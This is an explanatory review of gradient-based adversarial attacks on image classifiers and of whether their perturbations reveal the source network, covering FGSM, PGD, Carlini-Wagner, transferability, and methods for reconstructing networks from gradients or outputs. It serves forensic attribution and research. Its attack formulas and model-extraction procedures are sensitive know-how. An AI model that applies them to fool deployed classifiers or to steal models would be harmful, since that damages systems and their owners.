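# What Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks Reveal About the Model That Produced Them, and How Perturbation Strength Matters

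## How FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner compute a perturbation, and what it could reveal

A gradient-based adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The attack computes the change from the network's derivatives, which measure how the network's output responds to a small adjustment of each pixel. A person looking at the result usually sees nothing wrong. The derivatives depend on the network's weights, so the change depends on the network as well as on the image. Researchers have tried to use this dependence to infer from an attacked image what sort of network the attacker used. They tend to do better when the change is large, though not equally for every attack.

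The change is the *perturbation*, written δ, and the attacked image x' = x + δ is an *adversarial example*. The *source model* is the network whose gradients or outputs the attacker used to compute δ. Many papers call it the "victim model", which is confusing when an attacker computes an image on one network and then tries it on another. The second network is the *target model*, and the attack *transfers* if the image fools it too.

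### From pixels to an input gradient

To a computer, a colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255, so papers often use quantities like 8/255, which means eight brightness levels out of 255.

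An image classifier maps this list to a label. In these networks, each layer multiplies its input by weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function. The last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a *logit*. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier picks the most probable class.

A *loss* measures how wrong the network's answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and 10% gives about 2.3. Training computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

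An attacker leaves the weights alone and asks the same thing about the pixels. The answer is the *input gradient*, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), where L is the loss, θ the weights, x the image and y the label. For a CIFAR-10 picture it is another list of 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the image, saying how fast the loss climbs as that value goes up. The procedure that computes gradients in training, backpropagation, computes this one as well, so anyone who has the network can get it cheaply. (Query-based attacks do without it and work from the network's outputs alone.)

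### Measuring a perturbation

The attacks here measure the size of a perturbation with two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The *perturbation strength* ε is the largest size the attacker allows under the chosen norm.

A value of ε means little without its norm. An attack that changes each of the picture's 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 but an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the picture, changes each value by only 2.3 brightness levels, compared with 8 levels in the first attack. An ℓ2 attack can also concentrate most of its change in a few pixels.

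### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In FGSM, the attacker computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This suits an attacker who will accept any wrong label. To get a particular wrong label t, the attacker replaces the true label y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out. In both cases, the attacker then clips the result to keep every pixel in the valid range.

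FGSM discards the gradient's magnitudes and keeps only its signs. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, and no pixel could change by more than ε, the loss would increase most if every pixel moved by ε in the harmful direction. Even a pixel with a tiny gradient helps a little, so it moves the full distance too. For a linear score with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the score changes by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. Real networks are not linear, but they were close enough for FGSM to work. At ε = 0.25, it raised one simple classifier's error rate on handwritten digits to 99.9%.

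The sign operation limits what the perturbation can reveal about the gradient because it discards the size of each entry. Ignoring clipping and gradients of exactly zero, each entry of δ is either +ε or −ε, so it carries at most one bit of information, whatever the value of ε.

### PGD: many steps inside a fixed region

Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller stride and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. In the ℓ∞ version each round does

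δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the *projection*, which brings the perturbation back inside the budget if the step has carried it out. For ℓ∞ that only means clipping every entry of δ to the range from −ε to +ε. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 brightness levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. Seven steps could carry a pixel 14 levels, so the projection has real work to do. Pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign end up somewhere in the middle, and a PGD perturbation can therefore take more than the two values that FGSM allows.

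The ℓ2 version changes both halves of the round. In place of the sign it uses the gradient itself, divided by its own ℓ2 length so that the step has length α:

δ ← Π( δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂ ), with g = ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the single-step form of this, called Fast Gradient L2. If the total length of δ exceeds ε, the projection now shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion. This preserves relative magnitudes, so within a step, a pixel whose gradient is ten times larger than another's moves ten times as far.

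PGD usually starts from a random point inside the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack many times on the same image and the same network. The final losses were nearly equal, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the region, at angles close to 90° to each other. An investigator therefore cannot identify the source network by comparing a perturbation with a single stored reference for each network. If PGD leaves a trace of the source model, it must be a statistical regularity that many different perturbations share.

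### Carlini-Wagner: no budget at all

FGSM and PGD take a budget and look for the most damage inside it. The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fixes the damage instead, a particular wrong label t, and looks for a small perturbation that achieves it. The ℓ2 version of the attack, CW for short, solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x') = max( largest Z(x')ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x')ₜ ; −κ )

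Z stands for the logits. The difference inside f is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target label's logit, so it is negative once the target label is ahead. The *confidence margin* κ sets how large that lead must be before f becomes flat. Beyond that point, the optimiser can only improve the total by making δ smaller. With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used for their main attacks, it shrinks the perturbation until the target label is only just ahead. Mądry and colleagues also tried a high-confidence variant with κ = 50. To keep pixels in the valid range, Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise over w instead of clipping.

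The constant c sets how heavily the attack weighs misclassification against perturbation size. If c is too small, the optimiser leaves the image unchanged and the attack fails. If c is too large, the optimiser puts too much weight on misclassification and produces a larger perturbation than necessary. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely worked for c below 0.1 and always worked for c above 1, but with larger perturbations. They therefore use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works.

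In CW, c is not a strength setting, although it sits in the same column of the results tables as ε. Two images attacked at c = 1 can end up with perturbations of quite different lengths because one image was closer to a wrong label to begin with. Raising c from 1 to 10 also doesn't make the perturbation ten times longer. The CW setting closest to a measure of strength is κ, since a larger required lead generally takes a larger perturbation.

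*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of over a hundred attack implementations, makes the same distinction between fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. For a fixed-budget attack, researchers choose ε and report how often the attack succeeds. For a minimum-norm attack, the result is the size of the perturbation. The benchmark also showed that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results.

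CW is a good example of that. Carlini and Wagner evaluated their formulation with 20 rounds of search over c, each of 10,000 optimisation steps. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, who assembled a dataset of attacks in order to infer the design of the source models behind them, ran CW at preset values of c for at most 50 iterations. Their settings for all four attacks were these:

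| Attack | Set in advance | Values in Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ budget ε | 4, 8, 12 or 16 (÷255) |
| PGD ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ budget ε, step size α | the same four ε; 10 steps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 2 (÷255) |
| PGD ℓ2 | ℓ2 budget ε, step size α | ε = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1; 10 steps of ε/5 |
| CW ℓ2 | c and κ, no budget | c = 0.1, 1 or 10; κ = 0 |

At c = 1 their CW perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average ℓ2 length of around 0.33, or about one and a half brightness levels per value if spread evenly. An image file can only store whole levels, so saving the attacked picture rounds away a good part of the fine structure, and an investigator who receives the saved file gets the rounded version. Carlini and Wagner noted that rounding hardly matters for FGSM at ε = 0.1, but their own perturbations were small enough that they had to check the attack still worked after rounding.

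### Who wants to read a perturbation

This information could help a forensic analyst who has found an attacked image and wants to know how it was made. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded work on the problem through its Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (*RED*) programme, which covers falsified media as well as attacks on machine learning and aims to recover automatically the chain of tools behind an attack. In an adversarial attack, the source model is one of those tools. Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) reported the plan DARPA announced that July, which was to develop algorithms that identify the tools and then build large databases of them to support attribution and defence. DARPA's example was an intelligence analyst reviewing a video that an adversary had secretly altered.

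Inferring a model from adversarial images computed on it differs from stealing a model. In an older line of research, someone infers the design of a network they cannot look inside by repeatedly sending it inputs of their choice and studying the answers. Here, the analyst has no access to the source model, may not know who owns it, and has only the images the attacker left behind. Yao and colleagues stress this difference and give the case where it matters, in which an attacker computes an image on model A and uses it against model B. The owner of B can examine B but not A, so whatever they learn about A has to come from the image.

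### What the analyst has in hand

"The attack" can refer to three quite different objects, and results for one are weak evidence about the others. The analyst always has the *attacked image* x'. If the analyst also has the clean original, for example because the attacker started from a published photograph, subtracting it from x' gives the *true perturbation* δ. Without the original, the analyst can try to reconstruct the clean image and subtract the reconstruction from x', which gives an *estimated perturbation*.

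Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, compared how well an attack can be identified from its perturbation and from the attacked image. They attacked photographs with five methods, four of them at four strengths each, and trained a network to identify which of the 17 combinations had produced a given example. The network was right 99.4% of the time from the true perturbation and 54.8% from the attacked image, though the second figure varied widely between training runs. They also estimated the perturbation by compressing the attacked image as a JPEG, which they expected to remove much of the perturbation, and subtracting the compressed version from the attacked one. From this rough estimate, the network was right 85.1% of the time.

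All these attacks came from a single source network, so the experiment shows that a perturbation identifies the attack method and its strength, but not whether it can identify the network. The accuracy in the high nineties on true perturbations depends on having the clean original, which most analysts won't have, and the same caution applies to identifying the network.

### How much could leak

"The perturbation reveals the model" can mean at least three things, and they are far apart in difficulty.

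The most modest is to name a *design attribute from a fixed list*. Yao and colleagues call this model parsing. Their classifier chooses among five architectures, three kernel sizes (the width of the small window a convolutional network slides across the picture), three activation functions, and three levels of pruning (the share of weights the designer has removed). Random guessing would be right a fifth of the time on architecture and a third of the time on each of the rest. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) gives the general form for architectures, in which a function maps side information, such as a power trace or a plot of the training loss, to one of a known set of candidates. A perturbation can serve as the side information. However, a classifier limited to five known architectures will pick one of them even if the attacker used another.

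A stronger claim is that a perturbation can *identify one particular trained network*, not just its design. Two networks of identical design end up with different weights if they are trained from different random starting weights. There is some evidence that perturbations computed on such networks also differ. Mądry and colleagues trained a network that classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. A seven-step PGD attack computed on that network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, while the same attack computed on an independently trained copy reduced it only to 64.2%. Some of the perturbation's effectiveness was evidently specific to the network it was computed on, but this doesn't show that anyone could identify the network from the perturbation.

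These two claims are hard to separate in practice. Yao and colleagues trained 135 source models, one for each combination of attributes, and their standard test uses new images but attacks from the same networks. A correct answer of "kernel size 5" might therefore come from a trace shared by all networks with that kernel size, or from traces particular to the individual networks in the training data. Separating the two would require several networks of each design, with some kept out of the training data.

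The most ambitious claim is that perturbations could reveal the model's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on logistic regression, a simple linear model with one weight per pixel, trained to tell 3s from 7s. The input gradient of this model is the weight vector multiplied by a number, so the perturbation follows the signs of the weights, possibly all reversed. Comparing one attacked image with its original therefore reveals these signs but not the sizes of the weights, because doubling any weight leaves the perturbation unchanged.

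*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by the model it uses, the changes it can make, and the outcome it wants. The paper proves that, for linear models, given any attack and any choice of two of these, some choice of the third makes the attack optimal. Many different attackers therefore fit the same evidence. In experiments on two real datasets, the paper's method found attackers that reproduced the observed attacks perfectly, but its estimates of the underlying parameters were further from the truth than its initial guess.

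The result is about linear models, where the best attack is often the same for every input, so a second observation adds little. With quadratic models, the attack changes from input to input, so several observations together reveal more. Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's model with scores of 0.64 to 0.72 for quadratic models with 16 inputs, against 0.40 for linear ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than the starting guess and 1 is as good as knowing the truth. Image networks are far more nonlinear, which should help, but they also have thousands of inputs and far more weights to recover. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

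## 2013 to 2019: whether perturbations reflect the model or the data

The first experiments found that perturbations often fooled networks the attacker had never used, which would be unlikely if a perturbation depended only on its source model. They also showed that a new classifier could be trained on perturbations. Both results suggested that perturbations mostly reflect the training data, which would make them harder to trace to a model.

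### Perturbations that fool other networks

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, included a test of whether perturbations reflect the model or the data. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained three small networks. Two had the same layer sizes but learned from different halves. The third learned from the first half and had different layer sizes. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would cause an error, then tried the perturbed images on the other two.

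These perturbations had a root-mean-square size (the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of values) of about 15 brightness levels. In a second round, Szegedy and colleagues scaled them up to about 25. The table gives the target network's error rate for each direction of transfer.

| Source and target | Smallest perturbation | Stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images, different layer sizes | 6% and 26% | 96% and 98% |
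| Different training images, same layer sizes | 6% and 8% | 27% and 43% |
| Different training images, different layer sizes | 5% and 8% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2% to 3% | 3% |

When enlarged, a perturbation nearly always fooled a network that had different layer sizes from the network it was made for but was trained on the same images. It worked less than half the time on a network with the same design trained on different images. Sharing training data therefore mattered more than sharing a design, at least for three small networks on an easy task.

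Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran a larger test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used five networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Perturbations computed on one network, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 levels, fooled the others on 61% to 95% of the photographs. Random noise of that size fooled networks on 14% to 33%. Perturbations of 1.2 to 1.6 levels still fooled the network they were computed on every time, but fooled the others on at most 16% of the photographs.

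The architecture of the source model made little difference when the perturbations were large. Those from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 on 83% of the photographs, compared with 82% for those from ResNet-152 and 79% for those from ResNet-101. Small perturbations may have transferred better between models of the same family, although with 100 photographs the difference is only a few images. Those from one ResNet fooled the other ResNets on 7% to 16% of the photographs, but fooled VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on only 0% to 9%.

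A perturbation normally depends on the image as well as the network, so it is hard to tell what the network contributed. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that changes the network's label for most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of training photographs. If the current perturbation doesn't change a photograph's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that does, adds it to the perturbation, and projects the total back within the size limit.

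With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 levels, the resulting perturbation changed the source network's label on 78% to 94% of new ImageNet photographs. On other networks it changed the label on 39% to 74%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took this as evidence that the perturbations are universal across networks as well as across images, and even 39% is high for a network the algorithm never used. But the rates were also higher between networks of similar design. Perturbations transferred between VGG-16 and VGG-19, two depths of the same design, about 73% of the time. The rates between CaffeNet and VGG-F, two similar eight-layer networks, were within a point or two of that. No other pair got above 64%.

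### Learning from mislabelled images

The most direct evidence that perturbations reflect the data came from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They chose a random class t for each CIFAR-10 training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary trained network classify the image as t, and labelled the perturbed image t. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network from scratch on this dataset and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

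The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. A little of that accuracy may come from the visible content, which the attack can shift slightly towards t. A stricter version of the experiment controls for this by giving every image in a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs are labelled as cats, for example. A network that learned from what people can see would then call dogs cats and do worse than guessing, but the network trained on this version was still right 43.7% of the time.

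Ilyas and colleagues explain this with what they call *non-robust features*. A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes up and down with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is useful but non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse that relationship:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] < 0

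Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, including faint patterns that people don't notice. On this account, an attack towards "cat" strengthens the faint patterns that go with cats in the data, and the new network learns them. Any other network trained on similar data has probably learned some of the same patterns, so the attack transfers. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on perturbed images from one ResNet-50. Attacks computed on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

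This is good evidence that perturbations contain information about the classes, but much weaker evidence that they contain nothing else. The new network was trained only to predict the class, so its training did not reward learning any trace of the source model, however strong. Some perturbations also lack useful class features. Ilyas and colleagues mention a set that Preetum Nakkiran constructed not to transfer, and a new network could not learn a good classifier from it.

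Later theory shows how the training images get into the perturbation, though only for very simple networks. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network with one hidden layer, two classes, and training images that are nearly at right angles to each other as lists of numbers. After very long training, the network's decision boundary is a flat one, and the best ℓ2 attack on that boundary is

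δ = ε · t · v / ‖v‖₂, with v = Σₖ λₖ yₖ xₖ

Here t is the label the attacker wants, the xₖ are the training images, the yₖ are their labels, and the λₖ are positive weights. The perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images, which explains how another network could learn the classes from it.

The same researchers dropped the assumption about the images in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024). For a sufficiently wide network and the simplest loss, they proved that the perturbation points in the direction of

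(T/N) · Σₖ yₖ Φ(x, xₖ) xₖ + r

where T is the training time, N the number of training images, and r a remainder. The first term grows with training time and with the number of pixels, while r stays bounded apart from logarithmic factors. If T is zero, only r is left, and the perturbation then follows the gradient of the random starting weights. So longer training makes the perturbation more about the data and less about the particular random start.

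Even the data term depends slightly on the model. Φ is a weight that depends on how similar two images are, and its formula includes the slope of the activation function, so two networks with different activation functions would weigh the same training images somewhat differently. The theorem covers only ReLU and leaky ReLU, which differ in how they treat negative inputs, and does not establish whether the difference in weighting could be detected in practice.

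Both papers also find that a larger ε makes it easier for a second network to learn the classes from the perturbations. A stronger perturbation makes the data's contribution more visible too, so it does not automatically make it easier for an analyst to learn about the model.

### Gradient alignment

Transfer was never complete, and the missing part is what matters for tracing an attack. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what it depends on. Suppose an attacker takes one ℓ2 step on source model A. Write g_A for A's input gradient and g_B for the input gradient of target model B on the same image. The perturbation is

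δ = ε · g_A / ‖g_A‖₂

For a small step, B's loss rises by about δ · g_B, the sum of the products of matching entries. An attacker with access to B would have stepped along g_B and raised the loss by ε‖g_B‖₂. Dividing the first increase by the second gives

R = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖₂ ‖g_B‖₂)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call *gradient alignment*. If R is 1, the attack works as well on B as an attack computed on B itself. If R is 0, the step doesn't change B's loss, and if R is negative, the step makes B more confident of the right answer.

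The experiments used MNIST images of 8s and 9s, with linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks. The source and target models were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. When two models' gradients were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar and attacks transferred better between them. Targets with larger gradients were also easier to fool. Simpler source models, whose loss changed less when they were trained on a different sample, produced attacks that transferred better on average.

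These are averages. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites Katzir and Elovici (2021), who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen model.

On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of their five networks, which means the gradients were nearly at right angles. This seems hard to reconcile with the transfer rates of up to 95% in the same paper.

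A rough calculation resolves most of the conflict. A cosine of 0.02 is small, but it is well above the value of around 0.003 that is typical for two random directions in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks. At a cosine of 0.02, a perturbation of 23 levels still moves the image about half a level along the target's own gradient. By comparison, attacks of 1.2 to 1.6 levels were enough to fool their source network every time. The linear formula isn't reliable over such large steps, so this gives only the order of magnitude, but it fits Liu and colleagues' finding that small perturbations rarely transfer and large ones usually do.

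Their own explanation is geometric. They mapped how each of the five networks labels the images around one photograph, and the boundaries of the correctly labelled region lay close together for all five. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside that region, near the original photograph, where only it gave a wrong answer, so a small perturbation that lands there fools VGG-16 but not the others.

### The shared part and the model's own part

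One can picture each gradient as a sum of two parts, g_A = s + p_A and g_B = s + p_B. The part s is common to models trained on the same data, and p_A and p_B are peculiar to each model. If the three parts are at right angles and the two gradients have the same length, the cosine becomes

R = ‖s‖² / ‖g‖²

So R is the shared fraction of the gradient's squared length. Real gradients won't split this neatly, but under this simplification, R = 0.02 means that 98% of the squared length is in the part the two models don't share. The shared part can fool other networks and teach them the classes, but every candidate model has it, so only the unshared part can identify the source.

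The results from 2013 to 2019 are therefore less discouraging than they look. High transfer rates show that s exists and that a large enough perturbation contains plenty of it, but they don't show that p_A is small.

The part of a perturbation that helps identify a design attribute, rather than a particular network, is the part that networks with that attribute share and other networks lack. Liu and colleagues' cosine similarities hint that such a part exists. They were 0.03 or 0.04 between two ResNets, and 0.01 or 0.02 between a ResNet and one of the other designs. The universal perturbations also hint at this, since they transferred best within a family.

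An attacker can favour the shared part. Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on four networks together and tried them on the fifth. The perturbations fooled it on at least 94% of the photographs, although at about 17 levels they were smaller than the single-source ones. This is probably because a change that exploits one network's peculiarities does little against the other three, so the optimisation is less likely to produce it. The effect is clearer in targeted attacks. Perturbations of about 31 levels from a single network made another network give the chosen wrong label at most 5% of the time. With four source networks and perturbations of about the same size, the fifth network gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time.

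Attacks can also be specific to one model. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built attacks that target an image classifier's internal representations, the numbers it computes between the first layer and the last. On the source model, these attacks succeeded as often as ordinary ones, but they failed to transfer to other models. Gupta and colleagues argue that models take the same images as input but each has its own internal representations, so an attack on the representations transfers only if the two models' representations happen to be aligned. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), attacks on models that screen images for unsafe content succeeded 76% to 86% of the time on the source model and at most 3.7% of the time on three others. The paper attributes this difference to the models' different image encoders.

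Adversarial perturbations that transfer poorly to other models should contain more that is specific to their source model, and Yao and colleagues later measured how transfer relates to model parsing. But poor transfer alone isn't enough to infer the source model from its perturbations. They must also share some regularity, which may not be apparent from their cosine similarity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for the same GoogLeNet, shuffling the training images differently each time. The five had similar visible patterns, but the cosine similarity between any two never exceeded 0.1.

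## What an input gradient contains about weights and architecture

Any difference between two models' gradients must come from a difference in their weights or design. The chain rule, the rule for differentiating one function applied to the result of another, shows how weights and design affect the gradient. For ReLU networks, it gives an exact formula for the gradient. A network with two units is enough to show what an analyst could learn from the gradient and how much of it FGSM discards.

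### Weights, masks and class scores

The ReLU activation function is max(z, 0). It passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so its slope is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off. Let W₁ to Wₙ be the weight matrices of the layers. For a given image x, let D₁ to Dₙ₋₁ be *masks*, diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The logits are then

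Z(x) = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁ x + constant

where the constant collects the biases, fixed numbers that the layers add. A small enough change to the image switches no unit, so the masks stay the same and the network is exactly linear around x. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, use this form to reconstruct networks from their outputs. The gradient of the score for class k follows directly:

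∇ₓZₖ = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ ⋯ Dₙ₋₁ wₖ

Here wₖ is class k's row of the last weight matrix, written as a column. Backpropagation works through this product from right to left. It starts with wₖ, sets the entries for units that are off to zero, multiplies by the transposed weights of the layer below, and repeats the last two steps until it reaches the pixels.

In this formula the image affects only the masks, and everything else is weights. The last multiplication is by W₁ᵀ, so every input gradient is a weighted sum of the first-layer units' weight vectors. The formula also covers convolutional networks, because a convolution is multiplication by a matrix that is mostly zeros and applies the same few weights across the image. The kernel size and the stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) determine where the zeros are. With a different activation function, the masks contain its slopes instead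 of ones and zeros.

Attacks usually follow the loss, which mixes the gradients of all the class scores. Cross-entropy for the correct class y is −Z_y + log Σₖ exp(Zₖ), and its derivative with respect to Zₖ is the probability pₖ, minus 1 if k is the correct class. The probabilities sum to one, so the input gradient becomes

∇ₓL = Σ over k ≠ y of pₖ · (∇ₓZₖ − ∇ₓZ_y)

Suppose a network assigns a picture of a dog 90% for dog, 8% for cat and 2% for horse. The loss gradient is then 0.08 times the cat-minus-dog difference in score gradients plus 0.02 times the horse-minus-dog difference, so it mostly reflects how the network separates cats from dogs. The mixture varies from picture to picture. Its weights add up to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct label, so a network confident in that label has a small gradient. FGSM and ℓ2 PGD both discard this size, FGSM by taking signs and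 ℓ2 PGD by normalizing. CW's margin term, while active, instead contributes the gradient of a single difference, between the target label's score and its strongest rival's.

### A network with two units

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output. The first unit has weights (1, −2) and output weight 2. The second has weights (3, 1) and output weight −1:

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) − ReLU(3x₁ + x₂)

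At x = (1, 0), the units receive 1 and 3, so both are on, and the gradient is 2·(1, −2) − (3, 1) = (−1, −5). At x = (0, 1), the first unit receives −2 and is off, the second receives 1 and is on, and the gradient is −(3, 1) = (−3, −1). The output is −1 at both points, but the gradients differ.

Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (2, −4), which is twice (1, −2). The second unit was on at both points, so its contribution cancels, leaving the first unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight. Someone who can choose the points and see the exact gradients can therefore recover a row of the first layer's weights, up to that factor.

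FGSM discards this information because it uses only the signs of the gradient, which are (−, −) at both points. To raise the output, an attacker subtracts ε from both inputs at either point, so the two perturbations are identical however large ε is.

An ℓ2 step preserves the proportions within each gradient but divides the gradient by its own length. The two directions become about (−0.20, −0.98) and (−0.95, −0.32), and their difference is (0.75, −0.66), which is not a multiple of (1, −2). To recover a multiple of (1, −2), an analyst would need the original lengths, √26 and √10, which the attack discards.

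### Reconstructing a network from its gradients

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, turned this subtraction into a method for reconstructing a whole network. They had in mind a company that keeps its model secret but explains the model's decisions by publishing input gradients, which show which pixels mattered. The network in their theorem has one hidden layer:

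f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

Unit i has input weights Aᵢ and output weight wᵢ. Each unit is on at one side of a flat boundary and off at the other, and these boundaries divide the input space into cells. The gradient is constant within a cell and jumps by ±wᵢAᵢ across unit i's boundary.

The method searches a random line through input space for jumps in the gradient. If the gradients at two points on the line differ, at least one boundary lies between them, and the method halves the interval until it is so short that it very probably contains only one. The difference between the gradients at its endpoints is then wᵢAᵢ, up to sign. The search continues along the line until it has found all h hidden units.

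A jump doesn't show which side of the boundary the unit is active on. In the example, 2·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and 2·ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) both produce the jump (2, −4). Milli and colleagues determine the side in a second stage, using the network's outputs at 2h more points to set up 2h linear equations.

Their main assumption is that no unit's weights are a weighted sum of the other units' weights, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. They also assume that each Aᵢ has length one and that no two units have parallel weights, but rewriting the network satisfies both conditions. The method then succeeds with high probability after on the order of h log h queries. With d inputs, the network has dh + h parameters and each gradient supplies d numbers, so no method could succeed with many fewer than h queries. A version that uses only outputs needs about d times as many queries as the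 gradient version.

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues had no such guarantee. They trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original network, then measured how accurately the copy classified new images. With a small convolutional network, reaching 95% accuracy on MNIST took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for outputs alone. On CIFAR-10, the same design took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the copy was a ResNet-18 and the original was a VGG11. A copy that classifies well may also have different weights from the original.

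*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines the goal of reconstruction as an equivalent network, one that gives the same output on every possible input. This does not require recovering every weight exactly as it was, because swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged.

### What the work of 2025 and 2026 adds

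Newer work recovers deeper networks, and often without access to gradients. Shen and colleagues use only the raw outputs of fully connected ReLU networks. They find a point where a unit is just about to switch and compute

( f(x + ηΔ) + f(x − ηΔ) − 2f(x) ) / η

for a small step η in a direction Δ. On a flat stretch this would be zero. At the boundary it measures how much the slope changes along Δ, which is the same jump that Milli and colleagues find by subtracting gradients. Repeating it in many directions gives the unit's weights up to a scale and a sign. After recovering one layer, the method removes its effect and starts on the next.

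Earlier attacks of this kind assumed the attacker knew the number of layers and the width of each. Shen and colleagues guess the width and check the guess. If the guess is three units too large, for example, the weights they recover for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. In one test network, the statistic they use to detect those zeros dropped by about seven orders of magnitude as soon as the guess exceeded the true width. Their MNIST network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 10 outputs, or roughly 55,000 parameters. Recovering the network took 44 minutes by one method and two and a half hours by the other. They leave convolutional layers to future work, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses them.

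*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) also works layer by layer, for networks with polynomial activation functions. It estimates gradients from outputs, then relies on the fact that gradients at sufficiently varied points span the same space as the layer's weights. An ℓ2 perturbation could retain this trace, because rescaling a vector keeps it in the same space. In a fully connected ReLU network with 784 inputs and 64 first-layer units, single-step ℓ2 perturbations would all lie in the same 64-dimensional space, apart from the effects of clipping and rounding. An analyst with a few hundred of them could find that space. Perturbations from convolutional networks are mostly not confined in this way, because the first layer usually outputs far more numbers than the image contains and its weights span the whole input space.

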